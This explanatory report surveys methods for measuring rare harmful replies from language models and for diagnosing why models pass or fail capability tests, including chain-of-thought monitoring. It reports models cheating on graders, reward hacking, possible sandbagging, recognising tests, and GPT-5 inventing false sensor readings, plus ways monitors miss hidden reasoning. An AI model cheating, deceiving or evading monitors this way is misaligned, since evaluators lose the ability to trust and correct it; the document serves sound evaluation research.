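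False alarms also affect tests that count a request as soon as one reply is judged harmful. With 10,000 runs per request, a judge with the same error rate would flag 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Angell's judge probably had a lower false-alarm rate, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, one of the five models.

Counting how often a behaviour occurs measures the product, including any filters around the model. Anthropic runs biology and cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5.5 that can decline a request, so an evaluator should report requests declined by these classifiers separately from the model's own refusals. A hidden top-p cutoff could also remove the tokens that would have begun a harmful reply, in which case the 3/*N* bound would not apply to the model under other settings.

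### Scoring a chosen text with token probabilities

With token probabilities, an evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific harmful reply without sampling. The evaluator writes the reply, runs the model once over the prompt and reply, and multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens. This requires the weights or an interface that reports probabilities for text the user supplies, not only for tokens the model generates.

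Suppose the chosen reply has 12 tokens. The first has a probability of 1 in 10,000, because the model nearly always begins with a refusal, and each of the other 11 has a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole reply is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling that exact text once would take about 20 million runs on average, but its probability can be calculated from a single pass of the model over the text.

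The result is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, because the model could express the same content in many other ways. In the example, if nearly every reply that starts with the compliant token goes on to give the instructions in some wording, the elicitation probability is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 2,000 times the score of the chosen text. Adding the scores of several wordings raises the bound, but there are too many possible wordings to list them all.

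Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because it usually determines the answer before the scored text begins. If a reasoning model complies with a harmful request in one of every 10,000 chains of reasoning, scoring the harmful reply after one sampled chain will nearly always give a probability close to zero. The evaluator would have to sample thousands of chains to find one that leads to compliance, which is almost as much work as sampling full replies and counting the harmful ones.

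### From one prompt to a deployment

The 3/*N* rule also applies across prompts. If an evaluator draws *N* prompts at random from a population, runs each once and sees no instance of the behaviour, the average elicitation probability in that population is below about 3/*N*.

OpenAI used this kind of count on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its researchers took about 100,000 conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. An external evaluator can run the same test on any hosted model, and the output tokens would cost about $1,000 at one cent per reply.

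Providers can use a better sample of prompts. Before a release, OpenAI replays recent conversations from its own service through the new model to predict how often a behaviour will occur, then checks the predicted rates against real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats public chats as a useful starting point for audits when private logs are unavailable, but not as a replacement for representative traffic. It also warns that tests involving tools are harder, because the evaluator may have to reconstruct the files or websites that the model could change.

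The average rate of a behaviour across ordinary conversations is also a poor guide to its rate on the riskiest prompts. A deployment may involve many more prompts than any test, and some may be far more likely to trigger the behaviour than anything in the test set.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method that uses a small test to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

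1. Draw *m* test prompts from the same population as the deployment's prompts, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth marks the top 1 in 100. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above it: log(share) = aψ + b.
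4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts in the deployment, read off the score, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given level falls in a straight line at high levels. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way, by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, so the main evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

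As an example of the extrapolation, suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000. For simplicity, the line passes through these two points instead of ten.

| Share of prompts at or above this level | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 |
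| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.14 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which cuts −log *p* by a third. The forecast for the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 is therefore about 1.7%. Other prompts add to the risk, and summing the forecasts for all 100,000 gives about a 10% chance of at least one harmful reply when each prompt runs once.

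The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the probability for the top 1-in-1,000 prompt were about a third as high, at 0.003%, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it were about three times as high, the forecast would rise to 6%.

An evaluator who can only count replies would struggle to get these measurements. With 1,000 runs per prompt, even the prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of producing the behaviour at least once. If it does, the measured frequency is at least 1 in 1,000, which is at least ten times too high. Almost none of the other prompts produce the behaviour, and a frequency of zero has no usable score, so there are almost no points to fit the line to. This failed attempt would take a million runs and cost $10,000 at a cent a run.

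### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers measured the elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

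Most of these experiments used token probabilities. Some measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a brief answer on how to make chlorine gas. Others measured the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the prompt and the words before it. The second method depends on prefill, which Anthropic and Google have since removed, and it measures whether the model supplies the key detail after it has already started to comply.

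The table compares the forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | What counted as the behaviour | Average log error, line through top ten | Average log error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
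| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one instance | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

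The line through the top ten underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tended to overestimate, which is the less dangerous mistake in a safety test.

The paper also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. Its forecasts of the highest probability had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. An external evaluator could count these answers without token probabilities, because some system prompts led the model to choose them often. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

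Eight of the paper's ten authors worked at Anthropic, which made all the models they tested. They could use token probabilities that Anthropic has never sold to customers, along with base models and a version that didn't refuse. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the main experiments on those models or run them on newer ones. The paper simulates deployments with more prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts after seeing what fails, and the paper does not test its forecasts under such a shift.

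### Extrapolating from text alone

One of the paper's experiments is much closer to what an external evaluator can do. Jones and colleagues ran prompts repeatedly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the replies that contained a key word for the substance. This covers many wordings, but it can also count safety warnings that mention the key word. They ran each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, and increased this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced such a reply.

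Forecasts based on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts predicted the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 to 10,000 deployment prompts with an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. When no test prompt reached 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was above 50% in three cases out of four.

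These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, mainly because the behaviour was much more common. The worst prompts often elicited it in a large share of runs, so forecasts had less room to be wrong by orders of magnitude. The researchers excluded substances for which an early prompt worked more than half the time, but the method still needed ten prompts that produced the behaviour at least once in 100 to 500 runs, which means elicitation probabilities of at least a few in a thousand.

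Text alone can therefore support a forecast about more prompts, but only if some test prompts occasionally produce the behaviour. The large sample in the experiment served mostly to check the forecast, so making one is affordable. At a cent a run, testing 1,000 prompts would cost about $1,000 with 100 runs each and $5,000 with 500.

Counting also introduces an error that exact probabilities would avoid. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 1%. After 100 runs of each prompt, the ten highest counts will typically be between four and six by chance. A line fitted through those ten results would forecast a probability of roughly 10% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, when the true figure is 1%.

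As with agreement rates, measuring the selected prompts again with new runs reduces this error. In this example, the new counts would average one in 100 and the false trend would disappear. The new estimate may still be somewhat low, because the selection may miss some prompts that belong in the top ten. Jones and colleagues also suggest saving money by stopping early on prompts unlikely to be among the highest. This helps once some prompts have produced the behaviour, but not while every count is zero.

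### Making harmful replies more common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare event by sampling from an altered process in which the event is common, then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. They sample replies from an unsafe copy of the model and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

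estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of replies, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe copy's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the weights really were all equal, 500 replies would give a standard error of about 4% of the estimate. Counting harmful replies from the original model would take around five million runs to reach the same precision.

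Real weights vary a lot, so the saving is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

The unsafe copy is the original model with one direction partly removed from its internal activations while it runs. This direction separates the model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Removing too much of it makes harmful replies common but unlike the ones the original would write, which makes the importance weights more uneven. The strength of the removal is therefore tuned, and the copy is sometimes switched back to the original model partway through a reply.

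The method needs the model's weights. The paper leaves to future work a version that needs only prefill and output probabilities, and most leading hosted models offer neither. The paper's formula for reasoning models corrects for the reasoning as well as the answer, so an evaluator would need the probability of the complete raw reasoning. The experiments covered only models that answer directly. The estimates were checked against direct counts only for requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 runs, so the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, have no direct confirmation.

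Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, a finding that is useful even to evaluators who have only text. They had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 runs of the original wording drew at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of the requests, compared with 61% for the riskiest rewording of each.

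A bound on a single wording can be very tight but unhelpful. The $30,000 that pays for three million runs of one prompt would also pay for 1,000 runs each of 3,000 wordings, which would be much more likely to find a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues picked out the riskiest wordings with estimates that required the model's weights, so an outsider would have to find them by counting harmful replies.

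### Searching for rare prompts

Some methods estimate how often randomly drawn prompts trigger a behaviour, rather than how often a single prompt does. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how likely a random input is to make a small model output a particular token at temperature zero. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish words, in which they knew the probability of every token.

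The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Establishing the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to produce the target token in most cases.

Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling. They changed the input tokens in the ways that most raised the target's score, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. This requires access to the weights to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the score. Another method fitted a distribution to the model's final activations and extrapolated into its tail. It was less accurate, but it can produce an estimate without finding an input that triggers the behaviour.

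These results are far from a usable test of a hosted model. The behaviour was a single token, but Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also points out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The original comparison dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's method searches activations in stages, so it also needs access to the model's internals.

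*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged search that estimates how often random prompts produce extremely long outputs, using only prompts and replies. The researchers start with 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 that produced the longest outputs, and make small changes to these to generate 900 new candidates. A candidate replaces the prompt it came from only if its output is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The researchers then raise the threshold and repeat. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the final factor is the share of the last set of prompts whose outputs reach the target length.

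For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, then the target of 6,000. About 23% of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or 0.023%. This took 3,700 evaluations. Running 3,700 random prompts once each would have reached the target about once on average, and quite possibly never. For GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" effort, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%.

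The method depends on a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the behaviour. Output length works well, even though nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest outputs used the whole budget on hidden reasoning and left no visible text. The probability of dangerous instructions is harder to estimate because most replies are flat refusals that score zero, so the first stage cannot identify which prompts are closer to success. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates.

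The prompts were also artificial, consisting of 40 tokens chosen by a random procedure based on a small open model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models on the same random prompts, but the paper says they do not show how often customers will see the behaviour.

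### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the evaluator's access to the model and how rare the behaviour is. The table assumes the evaluator wants the elicitation probability of particular prompts, and its ranges are approximate.

| Access | More common than 1 in 1,000 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Rarer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Count repeated runs | Count for a few important prompts | Report the 3/*N* upper bound |
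| Token probabilities for supplied text, no reasoning | Count repeated runs | Score several chosen texts for a lower bound, and count for an upper bound | Score several chosen texts for a lower bound |
| Weights, no reasoning | Count repeated runs | Importance sampling with an unsafe copy | Importance sampling, with checks on less rare prompts |

To forecast behaviour across many prompts, an evaluator with suitable token probabilities can fit Jones's line to the scores of chosen texts. An evaluator with the model's weights can fit it to importance-sampling estimates, and one with only text can use it if at least ten test prompts produce the behaviour. The staged search is an option when the behaviour has a graded score and an artificial set of prompts is acceptable.

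For a leading hosted reasoning model, a reasonable first test is 1,000 varied prompts, including rewordings, with 100 runs each. If ten or more prompts produce the behaviour, the evaluator can run the 20 prompts with the highest rates another 1,000 times each and fit the line to the new results. At a cent a run, both rounds cost $1,200. If no prompt produces the behaviour, the 100,000 runs put an upper bound of 0.003% on the average elicitation probability across those prompts. The bound for any single prompt is still 3%, and the evaluator should report both figures.

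## Explaining a success or failure from a summary of the reasoning

Repeated runs show how often a model passes a test but not why, and the reason can greatly change what the score means. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

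A model may pass a test of a dangerous ability because it has the skill, it memorised the answer, the grader is flawed, or it got lucky. It may fail because it lacks the knowledge, runs out of budget, refuses, has a broken tool, or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). An evaluator will underestimate the danger if they mistake a broken tool for missing knowledge, and overestimate it if they mistake a memorised answer for skill.

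### The evidence from one coding task

Suppose a test measures how well a model finds security flaws. The model gets the source code of a small file-sharing program with a flaw that lets one user read another's files. It can open files, run commands, edit the code and use up to two million tokens. It has to find and repair the flaw, and then a grader runs hidden tests on the repaired program.

An external evaluator of a leading hosted model can read the final answer, a log of every tool call and result, and usually a summary of the reasoning. The table shows what these and the raw reasoning would typically contain.

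| Explanation | Final answer | Tool-call log | Reasoning summary | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass: skill | Repair also passes new tests | Model reads the code, reproduces the flaw, then edits | Short account of the flaw | The whole search, with its wrong turns |
| Pass: memorised answer | Repair closely matches a published one | Correct edit after little searching | Perhaps a remark that the program is familiar | Often such a remark |
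| Pass: flaw in the grader | Repair fails new tests | Sometimes a command that opens the hidden tests | Perhaps the plan to cheat | Often the plan to cheat |
| Pass: luck | Nothing unusual | One of several guesses works | Perhaps a mention of guessing | Doubt between several options |
| Fail: missing knowledge | Wrong repair | Model searches, then edits the wrong code | A mistaken theory | The mistaken theory and how it arose |
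| Fail: small budget | Unfinished or absent | Run stops at the limit | An unfinished plan | How close the model was |
| Fail: refusal | Usually an open refusal | Few or no commands | Perhaps the reason | Usually the reason |
| Fail: broken tool | Wrong or unfinished repair | Error messages | Perhaps a mention of the errors | How the model interpreted the errors |
| Fail: deliberate underperformance | Looks like an honest mistake | Looks like an honest mistake | Perhaps the intention | Sometimes the intention |

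The log is usually enough to identify a low token limit, a broken tool or an explicit refusal. Anthropic counts hidden reasoning toward a reply's token limit, so a run can hit the limit with almost no visible text. The API reports why the reply stopped, and a scoring script should save that reason.

The log is less reliable for detecting cheating. It records the command if the model opens the hidden tests, but the model might instead predict that the tests use only one file name and write a repair that blocks only that name. This would look like an honest but narrow repair. New tests would show that the repair is inadequate, but not whether the model's reasoning had identified the problem.

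Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause of failure to identify. A model that doesn't understand the flaw and one that hides its understanding can open the same files and make the same wrong edit. Only the reasoning might distinguish them, so it matters how much of that reasoning the summary includes.

### How providers produce the summaries

At Anthropic, a second model reads the reasoning and writes the summary, which the model under test never sees. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas. In a summary about a security flaw, a passing remark that the program looks familiar may not count as a key idea, although it could be the most useful sentence for the evaluator.

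The full text of the reasoning reaches the customer's computer, but only in encrypted form. The customer's program sends it back unchanged with the next request so the model can continue its reasoning after a tool call. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes a similar signed "thought signature" in Google's API.

Customers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens, not for the summary, so an evaluator can roughly estimate how long the model reasoned by subtracting the answer's tokens from the billed output tokens. If Anthropic bills 14,000 output tokens for a reply with a 1,000-token answer, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens of reasoning, however long the summary is.

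Anthropic's newer models can write progress updates for the user between tool calls. When the user asks for reasoning summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the summaries, so an evaluator can't tell which text summarizes reasoning and which is a message to the user. Anthropic also withholds some of the reasoning for safety reasons, and those blocks contain no readable text.

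Anthropic's documentation shows that access to raw reasoning has narrowed. In October 2025, Anthropic still returned the full reasoning of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and told customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. By November 2026, the equivalent guide stated that no display setting returns the raw text. That covers only API settings, so it doesn't rule out a private agreement. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the reply isn't a reliable way around the limit, because the model may refuse.

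There is very little direct evidence on what summaries leave out. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and one covered only the answer's format and none of the mathematics. No published experiment seems to have measured how many cheating or underperforming runs an evaluator would miss by reading summaries instead of raw reasoning.

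### What evaluators learned from raw reasoning

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is an early example of an external evaluator using raw reasoning to judge a leading model before release. According to OpenAI's system card, the report published with the model, METR worked for three weeks and could read the reasoning in some of its tests. METR used a monitor, another language model that flags suspicious transcripts, to check 789 runs for deliberate underperformance. The monitor found no clear evidence of it.

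People who read the transcripts found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was taking a test, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. The monitor's verdict did not cover this. In one run GPT-5 correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed the wrong evaluator.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that reviewing GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and exposed many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Without that assurance, a lack of suspicious passages would have been weaker evidence.

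METR had less raw reasoning to work with when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It looked at 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, from two versions of the model. A monitor checked 51 of them for signs of underperformance and flagged seven, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. METR had earlier found that this monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If it catches the same share of real ones, finding none in 51 transcripts rules out only rates of underperformance above about 7%. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

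Some of the raw text was also hard to interpret. In one run the model wrote about "code illusions", which METR took to mean that a solution might be invalid. A summary would probably have put this into ordinary English, which is easier to read but hides that the meaning is a guess.

METR's check for cheating in the same evaluation covered many more runs. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR wrote that it hoped to analyse reasoning across all its main runs in future, so it probably found most of the 14 from the model's actions and visible text. An evaluator with ordinary access could detect cheating this overt in the same way.

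In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its raw reasoning. METR found that the reasoning often identified the situation as a test and discussed the test environment. But identifying a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without cheating, which is why METR's three estimates of the time horizon were so far apart. Finding out would have required new runs with the loopholes closed.

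Raw reasoning can also explain a dishonest answer. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests in which GPT-5 reported false sensor readings. When the prompt gave the model a strongly worded goal, it typically reasoned that this goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. Without such a goal, it often produced convoluted justifications, and in one case it invented a backup refrigerator so that it could report its temperature. The false readings alone would not show whether the model was putting its instructions above honesty or rationalizing a false report.

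A summary of a model's reasoning is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw in a test. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a forum post from the evaluation company Andon Labs, quotes reasoning from GPT-5-mini about a conflict between the date in a simulation and the date supplied by OpenAI's system. The quoted text was probably a summary, because ordinary customers could see only summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning. The model's final answers might never have revealed this flaw.

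### Measured gains from reading the reasoning

Reasoning models often state an intention to cheat in plain words such as "Let's hack", according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. The paper cites March 2025 experiments by Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions. It also describes how evaluators can use the reasoning to find memorised answers or bugs in the testing software.

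OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this more systematically with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell why the behaviour changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solution methods and checked whether the monitor could identify which one the model had used. A third group checked whether the monitor could predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated.

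In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. The advantage tended to grow when the monitor itself reasoned for longer. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, so an evaluator who lowers the reasoning effort to save money may get less informative reasoning as well as worse answers. Reading the reasoning worked poorly on one test of whether models' moral judgments shift to please the user.

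*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a monitor detects cheating when it can't see the agent's commentary. The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass programming tasks without solving them as intended. This produced 3,632 cheating runs on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious these runs and 2,352 honest runs looked. AUROC measures how well the ratings separate the two groups.

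| What the monitor could read in cheating runs | Cheating runs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary and tool calls | 82% | 0.97 |
| Commentary without references to cheating, and tool calls | 62% | 0.95 |
| Tool calls only | 44% | 0.92 |

The drop in detection has large practical effects, even though the drop in AUROC looks small. If 40 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, about the rate METR found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the monitor with commentary would flag 33 cheating runs and 48 honest ones. From tool calls alone, it would still flag 48 honest runs but would catch only 18 cheating runs and miss the other 22.

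These figures probably don't measure the value of raw reasoning, because the three models are hosted and return at most summaries of it. Bercovich and colleagues most likely removed the agents' visible commentary instead. The instruction to cheat also made detection easier, because the original commentary still refers to it, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out. The honest runs had the same average suspicion score in all three comparisons, which suggests that they kept their commentary. If the monitor received only tool calls for honest runs too, the false-alarm rate might change.

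Asking the model follow-up questions recovers some of the missing information. OpenAI asked its models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their earlier reasoning was still in context. This improved detection, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the follow-up answer without the reasoning behind it, and an external evaluator sees little more than the answer.

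### What raw reasoning can leave out

Even complete raw reasoning may not contain the cause of an answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. The network can do only a limited number of steps for each token, so any long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A model that plans a complicated deception would probably have to write part of the plan down, but it can recall a memorised answer or take a simple hint without mentioning it.

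METR's progress report gives some support for this distinction. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that the model had used it.

Simple hints are a harder test of whether the reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. A researcher adds a misleading hint to a question, checks whether the model changes its answer to match, and looks for any mention of the hint in the reasoning. Chen and others found in May 2025 that reasoning models often fail to mention such hints. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight models, neither the reasoning nor the final answer showed any sign of the hint in 11.8% of the cases where it had influenced the answer.

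The final answer is much less informative than the reasoning. The same paper found that readers of the answer alone would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. The gap was wider for some models in *Lie to Me* (2026), where OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Summaries of that reasoning could acknowledge hints at any rate between these two, depending on how often the summarising model treats the hint as a key idea.

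Results from October 2026 weaken the assumption that when a model needs to reason to reach an answer, its reasoning always reveals how it got there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) includes hinted multiple-choice questions on which two small models chose the hinted answer only when they reasoned first. Monitors missed some of these cases. The common explanation that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason can't account for these failures, because the answer changed once the model reasoned.

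Training can also make the text less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained on flawed reward signals, which reinforce behaviour the developer didn't intend. On programming tasks, the reasoning sometimes shrank to short phrases that revealed nothing about the solution. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the two detection scores, which have a maximum of 1, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The monitor did better when gpt-oss models kept writing long reasoning that included a draft of the solution, because it could check the draft.

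According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), models trained directly not to have "bad thoughts" in their reasoning could learn to hide those thoughts and still misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, but METR said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

If the model writes that it plans to read the hidden tests, that is strong evidence of cheating, particularly if the log shows that it then read them. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, and weaker still in a summary, which can leave out parts of the raw reasoning.

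### Tests that do not need the reasoning

An evaluator who cannot see the raw reasoning can change one condition of the task and check whether the result changes. This often gives better evidence about a cause than the model's own explanation, but it takes more runs.

#### Memorised answers

Public tests lose their value once their answers leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, with SWE-Bench Pro because models had increasingly seen the older test's contents. OpenAI later reported that pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of that rise came from skill.

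To check for memorisation, the evaluator can write new versions of the tasks that need the same skill. In the file-sharing example, this could mean renaming the functions, moving the flaw to another part of the program, or translating the code into another programming language. Suppose a model solves 40 of 50 original tasks and 28 of the new versions, with 14 tasks solved only in the original version and two only in the new one. If both versions were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the new versions may simply be harder, so the evaluator should also run both sets on a model that finished training before the originals became public.

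The number of billed reasoning tokens is a second clue. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects cheating that the reasoning does not mention by measuring how much reasoning effort the model needs. An external evaluator can do this only crudely, by comparing token counts. If a model uses 400 reasoning tokens on the published task and 10,000 on a new version, it probably recognised the published one.

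#### Flaws in the grader

New tests that the model can't access show whether a repair works beyond the cases in the original grader. *hacktrace* (2026) mentions two benchmarks with such checks. EvilGenie combines held-out tests with outside judgments, while ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the task's instructions. A model can pass a contradictory test only by breaking the instructions, so the evaluator can count cheating without reading the model's reasoning.

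*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants shortcuts in 89 existing tasks and records whether the agent takes them. One shortcut is a hidden copy of the solution, and the other is access to the tests. The benchmark counts only the planted shortcuts, so it would miss any other loophole the agent exploits.

#### Missing knowledge

Hints can show which step the model fails at. In the file-sharing task, the evaluator might first supply a general plan, then the name of the faulty file, then the exact line. If the model succeeds only once it has the file name, it was able to write the repair but could not find the flaw without help. If it fails even with the exact line, the problem lies in writing the repair, in the tools or in the model's willingness to do the task.

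OpenAI tested GPT-5 on simulated computer networks with and without hints, running 30 trials per scenario. The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, solved no scenario unaided, but with a rough plan it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice unaided, and with hints it solved that one consistently and three others at least once. OpenAI thought the difference likely came from how each model constructs solutions, since the larger model's runs were typically shorter. When a smaller model beats a larger one, the larger model's failures may not come from missing knowledge.

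#### Small budgets

To find out whether a larger budget would help, the evaluator can run the tasks once with a generous token limit, then calculate the success rate at each smaller limit by counting runs that hadn't finished by then as failures. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a limit of 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. If the success rate is still rising at the largest limit, the score is a lower bound. A model told its limit may use tokens differently, so it is sensible to check the results with a few runs at the smaller limit.

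#### Broken tools

Before testing the model, the evaluator should run a known correct solution through the same tools and grader. If that solution fails, the problem is in the setup.

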